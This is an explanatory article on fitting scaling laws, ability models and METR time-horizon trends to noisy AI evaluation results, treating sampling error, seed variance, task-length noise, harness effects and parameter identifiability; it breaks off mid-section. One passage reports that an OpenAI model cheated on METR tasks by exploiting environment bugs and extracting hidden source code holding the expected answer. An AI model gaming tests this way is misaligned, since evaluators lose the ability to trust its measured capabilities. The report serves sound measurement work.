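# Fitting scaling and capability models to noisy evaluation results: identifiability and overfitting

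## What is fitted, and to what data

Researchers who forecast AI progress or plan a large training run usually fit a curve to measurements of AI systems. They choose a formula and adjust its constants, called parameters, until the curve passes close to the measurements. They then use the curve to predict something nobody has measured, such as the score of a system a hundred times larger or the year in which AI systems will manage month-long tasks. How reliable the prediction is depends a good deal on the data, which are often few and always noisy.

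In the best-known case, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues studied how to split a fixed budget of computation between a larger language model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, fitted curves to the results, and concluded that Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, should have been about four times smaller and trained on about four times as much text. They then built Chinchilla to those proportions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, and it outscored Gopher on a large range of tasks. This result confirmed the direction of the advice but could not check the exact size. One of the paper's three analyses put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, and training a single model cannot show whether 40 or 70 billion is better.

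Two years later, Meta's researchers used the same kind of reasoning for a far larger run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments using 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual unit of training compute) and an extrapolation to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute of the largest experiment. At that scale, the fit gave an estimate of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

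### The loss law

Both decisions started from the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. A formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its parameter count, training data or compute is a scaling law, and the one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has become the standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which the predicted loss approaches as N and D grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.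 If α = 0.3, for instance, doubling N multiplies A/N^α by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and leaves the other terms unchanged.

"Parameter" here can mean either one of the network's billions of weights or one of the five constants in the curve (E, A, B, α and β). Fitting the curve means searching for the values of those five constants.

Each data point is one finished training run, described by its parameter count N, its number of training tokens D and its final loss. Chinchilla used unusually many runs, 400-odd. Training runs are expensive, and the datasets behind scaling laws often contain only a few dozen points, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) note in *Ambiguous Fits*.

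For any trial values of the five parameters, the law predicts a loss for every run, and the difference between the observed and predicted loss is that run's residual. Least squares chooses the values with the smallest sum of squared residuals. That sum is one example of a fitting loss, the measure of mismatch that the estimation procedure minimises, which is different from the training loss on the vertical axis. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews more than 50 studies and lists least squares among the most common methods. Hoffmann and colleagues used a variant that gives outlying runs less weight, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later re-examined their estimates.

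The fitted law can be used to choose the network size N and the amount of training text D for a given compute budget C. Training takes about C = 6ND FLOPs, so at a fixed budget D equals C/(6N). Substituting this into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a best network size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law and got an exponent of 0.46, so with ten times the budget, the best network is about 2.9 times larger and is trained on about 3.5 times as much text. They note that for the same increase, the earlier scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implied a network 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text.

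E has dropped out of the calculation, so finding the right proportions requires good exponents but tolerates some error in E. Forecasting the finished model's loss requires an accurate E as well, because at large scale both penalties are small and E makes up most of the loss.

### From loss or scale to a benchmark score

Few people care about loss for its own sake. They want to know how a system will do on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Accuracy cannot rise beyond 100%, and on a multiple-choice test even a useless system scores at chance level, so researchers use an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, write it as a function of the loss L:

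Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Accuracy has a floor of b and a ceiling of a + b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. Accuracy rises as loss falls, so k is negative when a is positive. For questions with four options, b should be near 0.25.

Bhagia and colleagues chain two fits. They trained 16 small language models, four sizes for four durations each, and fitted the loss law to the 16 resulting losses on a benchmark's correct answers. They then fitted a four-parameter curve from loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 points because they included checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at intervals during training. These points all come from the same 16 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are very similar, so the effective number is much smaller, though how much smaller is hard to say. The researchers also added one artificial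 point, zero loss with perfect accuracy, to stop the fit from degenerating where the data were very noisy and the small models too weak for the task.

Accuracy can also be modelled directly as a function of compute, using the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. With the floor fixed at 0 and the ceiling at 1, accuracy is σ(a₁C + a₀), where C now stands for the logarithm of training compute and only the constants a₁ and a₀ are estimated. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fits this form to a family of language models with twelve compute budgets. Each of the twelve data points is an average over up to three training runs, with 64 attempts at every problem for each run. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the models stay at the noise floor until 10^22 FLOPs, so most of the points carry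 almost no information about where the curve rises.

Predicting a model's task performance from its loss requires two assumptions, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out. The first is that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. The second is that a logistic function describes the relation between loss and performance. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true.

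### Ability, difficulty and slope

Benchmarks wear out. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them, and systems from different years often have no test in common. A capability model gets round this by supposing that every AI system has an unobserved ability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on one scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the two-parameter logistic version:

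score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of system m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b the benchmark's slope, which psychometricians call discrimination. (These symbols are unrelated to the α and C above.) A system whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A system one unit above the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. The formula doesn't include a minimum score for guessing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing gives an expected score of 25% on four-option tests, but they preferred the simplest version that might work.

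Each data point is one system's score on one benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. The model has 255 unknowns: an ability for each system, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The researchers fix two of these by convention, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes no prediction. There are about five scores per unknown, but they are unevenly spread, since a system needed results on only four benchmarks to enter the dataset.

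The research institute Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits the same model to finer data for an index of mathematical ability, where each data point is a result on one question instead of an average over a whole test.

The estimated abilities often serve as data for later analyses. Ho and colleagues fit a line to the abilities of the best systems at each date and estimate a rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a model with the same components to adjust the price of AI services for quality, and warns that error in an estimated quantity carries over to any index built on it.

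### The time horizon and its trend

An ability score has no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supplies one by measuring task difficulty in human working time. An AI system's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated probability of success, usually 50%. People often misread it as the length of time the system can work unattended.

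The estimate has two stages. In the first, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit a separate logistic curve for each AI system:

p(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time skilled people take to complete the task (the geometric mean over their successful attempts), h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is its slope. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the probability is one half. This is the ability model with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty, and with a slope that belongs to the AI system instead of the test.

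The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1 (with natural logarithms). At β = 0.9, the slope is gentle enough that a task twice as long as h still has a predicted success rate of about 35%, so it takes many tasks to locate h.

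The raw data at this stage are successes and failures, which statisticians usually analyze using the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes for given parameter values. Maximum likelihood chooses the values of h and β that maximize it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that the ordinary way of fitting a logistic curve does this and assumes that all attempts are independent. They add that the assumption is certainly wrong, though the curves may still be right. METR's tasks come in families whose members resemble one another, so METR gives the large families less weight.

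In the second stage Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line, by least squares, to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date:

log h = c + g × (release date)

The horizon doubles every (log 2)/g days, where g is the fitted daily growth rate. Kwa and colleagues estimated this doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The first stage doesn't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, the logistic curves don't force the horizons to grow exponentially. The forecast comes from extending the trend line. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, was 110 minutes, and it would have to grow by a factor of about 91, or six and a half doublings, to reach a working month of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, that would happen around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

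Data points are hardest to count here. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each of 170 tasks, and those roughly 1,360 attempts produced one horizon per system. They fitted the trend to twelve frontier systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that later measurements took six runs per task and about 1,000 runs per system, again for a single point. More attempts make each point more precise but do not add points to the trend line.

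According to the same METR page, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite then in use. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

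### Error, range and four ways to go wrong

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount it would vary if someone repeated the study with new data of the same kind. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. For complicated fits, researchers often use the bootstrap, which means refitting the model to many resampled copies of the data and measuring the spread of the estimates.

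Two intervals around what looks like the same trend can measure different sources of uncertainty, depending on what was resampled. Kwa and colleagues resampled task families, tasks and attempts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business that extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working year, resamples the AI systems instead and acknowledges that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

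Interpolation is prediction within the range of scale, date or difficulty that the data cover. Extrapolation is prediction outside that range, and it depends on the formula holding where nobody has checked it. The plan for Llama 3 and the forecast of month-long tasks are both extrapolations.

A fit can mislead in four ways that are worth keeping apart:

1. The data are noisy. METR's interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports.
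2. The data do not determine a parameter. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can give wildly different ceilings, which is one reason why METR does not fit such a curve to its trend.
3. The curve overfits, which means that it follows the noise in the results and matches them better than it predicts new ones. A close match is cheap when points are few: Ho and colleagues could account for 97% of the variation in log horizons from scores on one mathematics benchmark, but discounted the result because only about ten systems had both measurements.
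4. The formula has the wrong form. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, where METR's logistic curve assumes a steady increase.

Repeating the same measurements reduces noise but doesn't help estimate a ceiling that no system has come near. Only results from higher up the curve can do that. Testing the curve on results left out of the fit usually reveals overfitting, but a curve with the wrong functional form can still pass if those results come from the same range as the rest.

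## Where the noise in evaluation results comes from

Every point in a fit differs from the quantity it is meant to measure. Some of this error averages out over more questions, some over more attempts or training runs, and some doesn't average out at all. Anyone fitting a model has to know how to distinguish these kinds of error, because a single number, at best with an error bar, doesn't separate them.

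### A finite set of questions

Take a benchmark of n questions on which a system answers a share p correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so the score is an estimate of what the system would get on the whole pool. If the questions are independent and every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

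SE(p) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 questions this comes to 3.2 percentage points at 70% accuracy and 1.5 points at 95%, so precision seems to improve towards the ceiling. On the scale that matters for logistic curves it gets worse. A logistic curve becomes a straight line when accuracy is converted to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and ability models work on that scale. A small change in p changes the logit by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, which gives

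SE(logit p) = 1/√(n p(1 − p))

With the same 200 questions, the standard error in logits is about 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.32 at 95%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an error of 0.32 logits equals 0.32 units of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best systems gain 0.55 units a year, so an ability estimate based on a single score of 95% has a standard error equal to about seven months of progress.

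A fit should weight each point by the inverse of its squared standard error. On the logit scale, this gives the point at 70% 4.4 times the weight of the point at 95%. Ordinary least squares on logits weights them equally, so noise in the nearly saturated results distorts the fitted line. Least squares on the raw accuracies gives the point at 95% too little weight, because on that scale it is the more precise of the two. Maximum likelihood on the counts of right and wrong answers weights the points correctly without adjustment, as long as the answers are independent. It can also handle a perfect score, whose logit is infinite.

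### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller separates this luck from the difficulty of the questions. With K attempts at each question, the variance of the benchmark score (its squared standard error) is

Var = (V_q + V_a/K)/n

V_q measures how much the chance of success varies from question to question, and V_a is the average variance of a single attempt at a given question. More attempts per question reduce only the contribution from V_a. In Miller's worked example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. Two attempts instead of one reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

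Repeated runs help even less on METR's tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, six runs per task reduce the variance by only 28%, compared with 83% for six independent observations, so the six runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Treating METR's thousand or so runs per system as a thousand independent observations would therefore give far too narrow an interval.

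*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary by chance between identical runs. It tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools) and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory remove the randomness, but it didn't, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small variations of their own. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and produced different solutions.

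Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many reported gains of 2 or 3 points may be noise. That seems right, but the binomial error already includes this variation between runs. One of their agents averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial formula for 500 tasks gives a total error of 2.1 points. Since the components combine as squares, the choice of tasks accounts for roughly another 1.5 points. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs also get expensive quickly. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues shows that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

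A comparison between two systems can be more precise than either score alone, because much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels when both systems answer the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates this effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, two systems have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analyst treats their scores as independent. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many model pairs, Wang finds that the noise from attempts usually exceeds the noise from questions in paired comparisons.

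When all the points used to fit a curve come from one benchmark, an unlucky choice of questions tends to move them together, so the error does not show up as scatter around the curve. Wang makes the same point about plots of a score during training, which show the noise in the answers but not the noise from the selection of questions. A tight fit is therefore good evidence about future scores on that benchmark but weaker evidence about the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

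### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or the same question in several languages. A system that misreads the text will probably get several answers wrong at once, so the answers carry less information than their number suggests. With groups of equal size m and a correlation ρ between the results within a group, the binomial standard error has to be multiplied by

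√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Miller computed standard errors with and without this kind of correction for Anthropic models. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies a ρ of only about 0.28, yet the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by just 10%. Llama 3's published confidence intervals did not account for grouping, and Miller thinks those for reading comprehension are probably too narrow.

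METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. In the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts as four tasks. Omitting this weighting changes the horizons by less than 10%. The horizons depend far more on which families happen to be in the suite. METR's bootstrap accounts for this, and the resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

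When METR excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other systems, the horizon changed by 5 to 10%. A handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well, caused nearly all of its drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR interprets the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

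### Differences between training runs

Training also adds noise. A scaling law describes what a given network size and amount of text produce in general, but each training run gives only one of the possible results. Results vary with the network's random initial weights, which are set by the seed, and with the order of the training text. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian deep learning, splits the variance of a test result into evaluation noise, which arises with a fixed model, and the variance between training runs. A larger test reduces the evaluation noise but not the variance between runs.

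Training the same model repeatedly is expensive, so direct measurements of the variation between runs are rare. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed. The researchers tested 21 checkpoints of each run on 13 benchmarks and found that the spread in scores between seeds was generally much smaller than the 95% interval for a single model.

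That comparison flatters the seeds a little. It sets one standard deviation against the half-width of an interval, which is nearly two standard errors. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 puts the two on the same footing (all values in percentage points):

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
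| ARC-C | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the last three benchmarks, and on two more of the 13, scores vary between seeds by more than the total binomial error. Independent chance on each question can't produce that much variation, so changing the seed must shift many answers in the same direction. Binomial error bars on such a benchmark are too short for fitting a scaling law, however many questions it has.

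In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) estimate this noise with less compute, using the last few checkpoints of a single training run. To check this estimate, they trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with the text in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for text order). On ARC Challenge, scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. A scaling law fitted only to final checkpoints therefore depends on whether each run's score happened to be high or low when training stopped.

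Heineman and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to small models and predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters on 30 benchmarks. The prediction error tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's score was noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.65. Some of that correlation may be an artefact, because they divide both the noise and the error by the score, and a low score inflates both. They also tested the effect of noise directly, which is more convincing, by averaging each small model's last few checkpoints, scored by the probability given to the correct answer. This reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. For the average over all tasks, the error fell modestly, from 1.03% to 0.86%.

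### Error in the explanatory variable

The usual fitting methods attribute all the error to the vertical quantity, such as the score or the success rate. Often the horizontal quantity is uncertain too, and the consequences are different. Suppose that y = a + bx, but the analyst records w = x + u instead of x, where u is noise unrelated to x. As the number of points grows, the fitted slope approaches not b but

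r × b, where r = σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_u²)

Here σ_x² is the variance of the true values of x and σ_u² is the variance of the noise. Statisticians call r the attenuation factor. It is below 1 whenever there is noise, because noise spreads the points out horizontally without changing their heights. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has one of 1, r is 0.8 and the fitted slope is 20% too flat. Adding more points with the same amount of noise makes the slope estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

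The horizontal axis of METR's logistic curves is the logarithm of task length. METR bases task length on successful human timings, which it calls baselines, or on a researcher's estimate when it has none. In a March 2026 note, METR measured the noise in both, using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an estimate and a baseline. About 80% of individual baselines were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. With n successful baselines, the variance falls to 0.78²/n. The published intervals for the horizon do not include any of this noise.

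The attenuation factor holds only approximately for a logistic curve, but it explains the direction of the bias. The flattened curve pivots around the middle of the range of task lengths, so the distance from the middle to the point where the curve crosses 50% grows by a factor of about 1/r on the logarithmic scale. If r is 0.9 and a system's true horizon is ten times the typical task length, the estimate will be about 10^(1/0.9), or 12.9, times the typical length, which is 29% too long. Estimates for horizons near the middle are barely affected. The flatter slope also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, which tends to make the 80% estimate too short.

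METR's findings fit this pattern. The noise made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, probably inflated those of the strongest systems, and lowered 80% horizons fairly consistently. The inflation also makes sense because the longest recorded times in a noisy set are likely to be exaggerated, and the strongest systems' horizons depend on the tasks with those times.

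To estimate the size of the bias, METR used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It starts by making the data worse. METR multiplied the recorded task lengths by random factors whose variance (in logarithms) was λ times the estimated variance of the existing noise. It created 200 such datasets for each value of λ and refitted the horizon to every one. It then described the growth of the horizon with a curve:

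horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(cλ)

The real data correspond to λ = 0 and already contain one dose of noise. Noise-free data would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon times exp(−c). The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

That figure deserves little trust, as METR acknowledges, because there are no data at negative λ and the correction depends entirely on extrapolation. Results varied widely even where there are data. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 0 to 150% (the 95% range). The correction also depends on the choice of success curve, and was only 6% when all AI systems shared one slope. Overall, METR guesses that the 50% horizons of frontier systems should be reduced by about 30% to correct for noise in task lengths,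 but it cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. In a cruder check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours long lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, or three and a half months at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated. If the reduction applies only to the newest systems, the trend line is too steep and too high at its end, and the error grows as the line is extended into the future.

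### Shifts that more data do not remove

Prompts, computing resources and scoring rules can shift a whole set of results in one direction. If the shift has size s and the standard error is SE, the typical error of a score is √(s² + SE²). With a shift of 6 points and a standard error of 2.1, the typical error is 6.4 points. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error but reduces the typical error only to 6.1 points.

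A shift that is the same for every point may do little harm to a trend, since it raises or lowers the curve without changing its slope, but shifts are seldom uniform. Madaan and colleagues compared two ways of asking the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the standard format the model picks the letter of an answer, and in the other it assigns probabilities to the answers' full texts. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with texts. The ten small models did better with texts, averaging 37%, than with letters, where they averaged 26%, about what guessing gives. A scaling curve through the letter scores would stay flat and then jump, while the same models' text scores would rise much earlier. The format changes the shape of the curve, and no number of extra questions would show which shape describes the models' knowledge.

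Computing resources have a similar effect on agents, which write and run programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six levels of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with the most resources than with the least. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and score differences stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the model could use solutions that needed more memory, so the benchmark measured something slightly different. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The makers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

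Scoring rules can matter much more than this. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on what happens to those runs:

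| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three ways to score runs where the model cheated is clearly right. The model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something other than the skill being measured. Discarding the runs left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting estimates as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that is over two and a half years of trend.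 Running more tasks would narrow the interval around each estimate but would not bring the three closer together.

The harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test, can have an effect of about the same size. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues against this setup because it discards the model's private reasoning after each move. On the public games, keeping that reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the organisation behind the benchmark later measured an even larger effect.

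According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. These two scores also come from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting for both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the low setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%. Because the gap changes with the effort setting, subtracting a fixed correction won't convert one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize treats the first kind as a comparison of models under identical conditions and the second as a measure of how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. Either is reasonable to measure, but a trend line needs to use the same kind of score throughout.

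Some press reports compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. On the logit scale used by ability models, the gap between the two systems is 3.0 with matching harnesses and 9.4 with different ones.

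## When data determine a parameter: structural and practical identifiability

Sometimes two sets of parameter values predict exactly the same loss for every training run in a study, so even perfect measurements could not show which set is right. This is a failure of structural identifiability. More often the predictions differ, but by less than the noise. This is a failure of practical identifiability, and it needs a different remedy.

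### Two definitions

Write θ for all the parameters of a model together, f(x; θ) for its prediction at x, and x₁, …, xₙ for the design, meaning the sizes and token counts of the training runs. The model is structurally identifiable on that design if

f(xᵢ; θ) = f(xᵢ; θ′) for every i implies θ = θ′

*On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to one parameter at a time, since a model can determine some of its parameters and not others. Ability models fail the test, so Ho and colleagues had to fix two of their unknowns by convention. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) note that unidentified parameters cannot be consistently estimated, so their estimates need not approach the true values however much data is collected.

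Practical identifiability depends on the noise as well as the design. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, wrote for biologists who fit differential equations to measurements of cells. They call a parameter practically non-identifiable if the fitting loss has a unique minimum but the parameter's confidence interval extends to infinity in at least one direction. Forecasters need a stricter standard, which is that the interval be narrow enough for the decision at hand. For example, an interval from 1 to 3 for the irreducible loss is finite but almost useless to them.

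More or better measurements of the same kind will eventually resolve a practical non-identifiability, but Raue and colleagues point out that a structural one requires a new kind of measurement.

Both properties are distinct from goodness of fit. A curve can pass through every point while two of its coefficients remain undetermined, as an example below shows. A straight line fitted to thousands of points from a curve has a precisely determined slope but fits badly. Predictive accuracy is distinct from both identifiability and fit. A model with undetermined parameters may predict well as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, and a model of the wrong form may forecast badly even if all its parameters are precisely determined.

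### Which runs identify the loss law

The loss law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has five parameters. Suppose that all coefficients and exponents are positive and the losses contain no noise. Train networks of sizes N, rN and r²N on the same number of tokens, and call their losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. E and the data term are the same in all three, so they cancel in the differences, and

(L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃) = r^α

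This gives α. The difference L₁ − L₂ then gives A, and subtracting A/N^α from L₁ leaves the constant E + B/D^β. Varying D in the same way at a fixed N gives β and B, after which E follows by subtraction. One run can belong to both series, so five runs are enough for five parameters. Two network sizes would not be enough, however many token counts the researchers tried at each, because two values of E + A/N^α cannot determine the three unknowns E, A and α.

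Now suppose that every run uses the same number k of tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. On this line the law becomes

L = E + A N^(−α) + B k^(−β) N^(−β)

Nothing in this expression says which of the two shrinking terms belongs to the network and which to the data. Exchanging them gives a second set of parameters:

A′ = B k^(−β), α′ = β, B′ = A k^α, β′ = α

Substituting these into the law with D = kN reproduces every loss exactly. Away from this line, the exchanged law predicts for the pair (N, D) what the original law predicts for (D/k, kN). Those two runs use the same compute, because the product of size and tokens is the same, but one trains a larger network on less text.

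This reverses how a growing compute budget should be divided between network size and text. The best network size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) under the original law and as C^(α/(α+β)) under the exchanged law, so Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.46 would become 0.54. With ten times the budget, the best network under the exchanged law is 3.5 times as large and trained on 2.9 times as much text, rather than 2.9 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much.

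The two laws' forecasts can also differ noticeably. Suppose N and D are measured in multiples of their values in the smallest run on the line, and the original law has a network term of 0.3/N^0.4 and a data term of 0.5/D^0.3. When N and D are both 10, both laws predict a loss of E + 0.370. When N is 10 but D is 1,000, the original law predicts E + 0.182 and the exchanged law predicts E + 0.270.

If α = β, the problem is worse. The law on the line reduces to

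L = E + (A + B k^(−α))/N^α

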